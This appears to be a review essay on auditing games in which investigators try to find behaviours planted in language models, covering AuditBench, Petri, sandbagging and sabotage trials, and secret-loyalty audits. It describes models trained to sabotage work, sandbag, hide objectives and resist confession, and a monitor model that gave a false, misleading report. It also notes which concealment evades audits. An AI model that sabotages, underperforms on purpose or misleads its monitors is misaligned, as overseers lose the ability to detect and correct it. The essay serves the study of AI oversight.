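Extra evidence could make an investigator worse at finding some planted behaviours. Agents that read the records of probing conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with records used their questions to test ideas from those records, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. The records came from Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic whose standard instructions focus on high-stakes sabotage. Agents with the records were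 better at finding a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the records), but worse at finding one with strong views on animal welfare (37 compared with 60).

### What access to internals adds

Before any of these trials, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs, partly because nobody can try every possible input. The paper called for letting auditors inspect the model's internals and train it further. It also called for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

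Their case rested on reasoning and existing research into attacks and explanations. The blind trials add measurements of how much each kind of access helps. Support is clearest for access to training data, which helped Anthropic's agent win the hidden objective game. The results for access to internals are mixed. In *AuditBench*, the best black-box tools beat every tool that read or altered internals. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

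Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, suggest why such comparisons vary. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a false one. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any method that read the models' internals. When they were missing or false, the best internal methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

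Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a newer method in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained an add-on that makes such a model state what it has learned. Attaching the add-on requires access to the model's weights. An investigator with it succeeded 59% of the time in *AuditBench*, only about one percentage point more than with the best black-box tool in the table. On a copy of the model from the hidden objective game, the add-on drew out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to think of that as the cause of the behaviours.

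Auditors with access to a model's internals sometimes still need to guess what behaviour to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose hidden behaviour by training a model a little further, but the auditor first needs examples of the behaviour they suspect.

### Trials that include normal models

In *AuditBench*, every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A real auditor may be examining a model with nothing seriously wrong, and has to follow up every false lead. Some trials therefore include models without the planted fault.

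Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher given two hours then classified all five models correctly.

Petri's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, neither the overall summary nor the average scores differed noticeably from the normal models'. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many showing unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A deliberately vague score for bizarre behaviour led him to many of the incriminating examples, which is some support for using broad rules to decide what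 to read.

This is strong evidence that a sample can contain a failure that does not show up in its summary scores. It is weaker evidence about unanticipated failures, because the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage and nobody had trained the models to hide it.

Investigators did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Two of the five models were sandbagging, and the other three had harmless oddities that were meant to mislead. The investigators classified only one of the five correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models, a kind of access that Casper and colleagues had recommended. Tossing a coin would have given two or three correct answers on average. The investigators had mistaken harmless oddities for signs of sandbagging,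 so part of their difficulty was recognising which odd behaviour mattered.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured false alarms in a simpler setting. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed these with eight unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of those. But a program could check some of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the problems that failed were real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable problems were ones the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models.

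The instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written by people who knew those kinds found all 24 flaws. The experiment shows that a language model can find new instances of a named kind, but Liu and Yang say it doesn't show what happens when the kind isn't named. A partial description can decide whether investigators find anything. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits detected a planted loyalty only when the investigators knew whom it served, and seldom even then.

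### Planted and natural failures

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that tools detect easily, and the training documents may describe the behaviour explicitly. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools could find a quirk from a model's internals still depended strongly on the training method, and quirks planted with the more realistic methods were often harder to find.

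They also had a language model read replies to prompts that had nothing to do with the quirks. For most models, this revealed almost nothing about the quirks. The quirks were common in the right context, but a sample of prompts from other contexts did not elicit them.

Planting a failure can also make it harder to find than one that arose naturally. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training often damages a model's other abilities. One of the car-buying models from *Pando* had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no reasons when asked, as a naturally flawed model might have done, and audits of it were less successful. Many games also train the model to conceal its behaviour, whereas the travel assistant's training may not have taught it to hide that it was only pretending to search.

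*Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments on Marks's post that current models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes it easier to find their hidden aims by probing their behaviour. He doesn't expect such probing to work on the future systems that worry him most.

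### Behaviours that the designers did not imagine

In all these trials, designers can plant only behaviours they have already thought of, and better training methods can't remove this limit. Someone therefore already knows about each planted behaviour, even if the investigators don't anticipate it. Several of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, including flattery and invented citations, were already familiar from ordinary chatbots. An investigator model's training data probably included descriptions of them, so the model may only need to match the evidence to one of those descriptions.

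Marks proposed measuring progress in auditing by agents' success in such games. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that great scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that predicting which problems a new theory will solve is about as hard as inventing the theory. Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence that an insight is real, and that critics should say what is wrong with this particular measure. Both points seem right. The games can show that one method of forming hypotheses is better than another, but only for hypotheses that a designer could write down beforehand.

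In *AuditBench*, an investigator gets no credit for finding a real fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have such faults, because they did not remove the original model's quirks. In a study by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher came across an unplanted fault when a supposedly normal model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report.

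Marks suggests adding trials with failures that arose naturally. For example, researchers could give investigators the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, see whether they identify the problem, and check their answer against what later became known about the model. But the investigators must not already know about the failure, and if the investigator is a language model trained on text from after April 2025, its training data may well include accounts of it.
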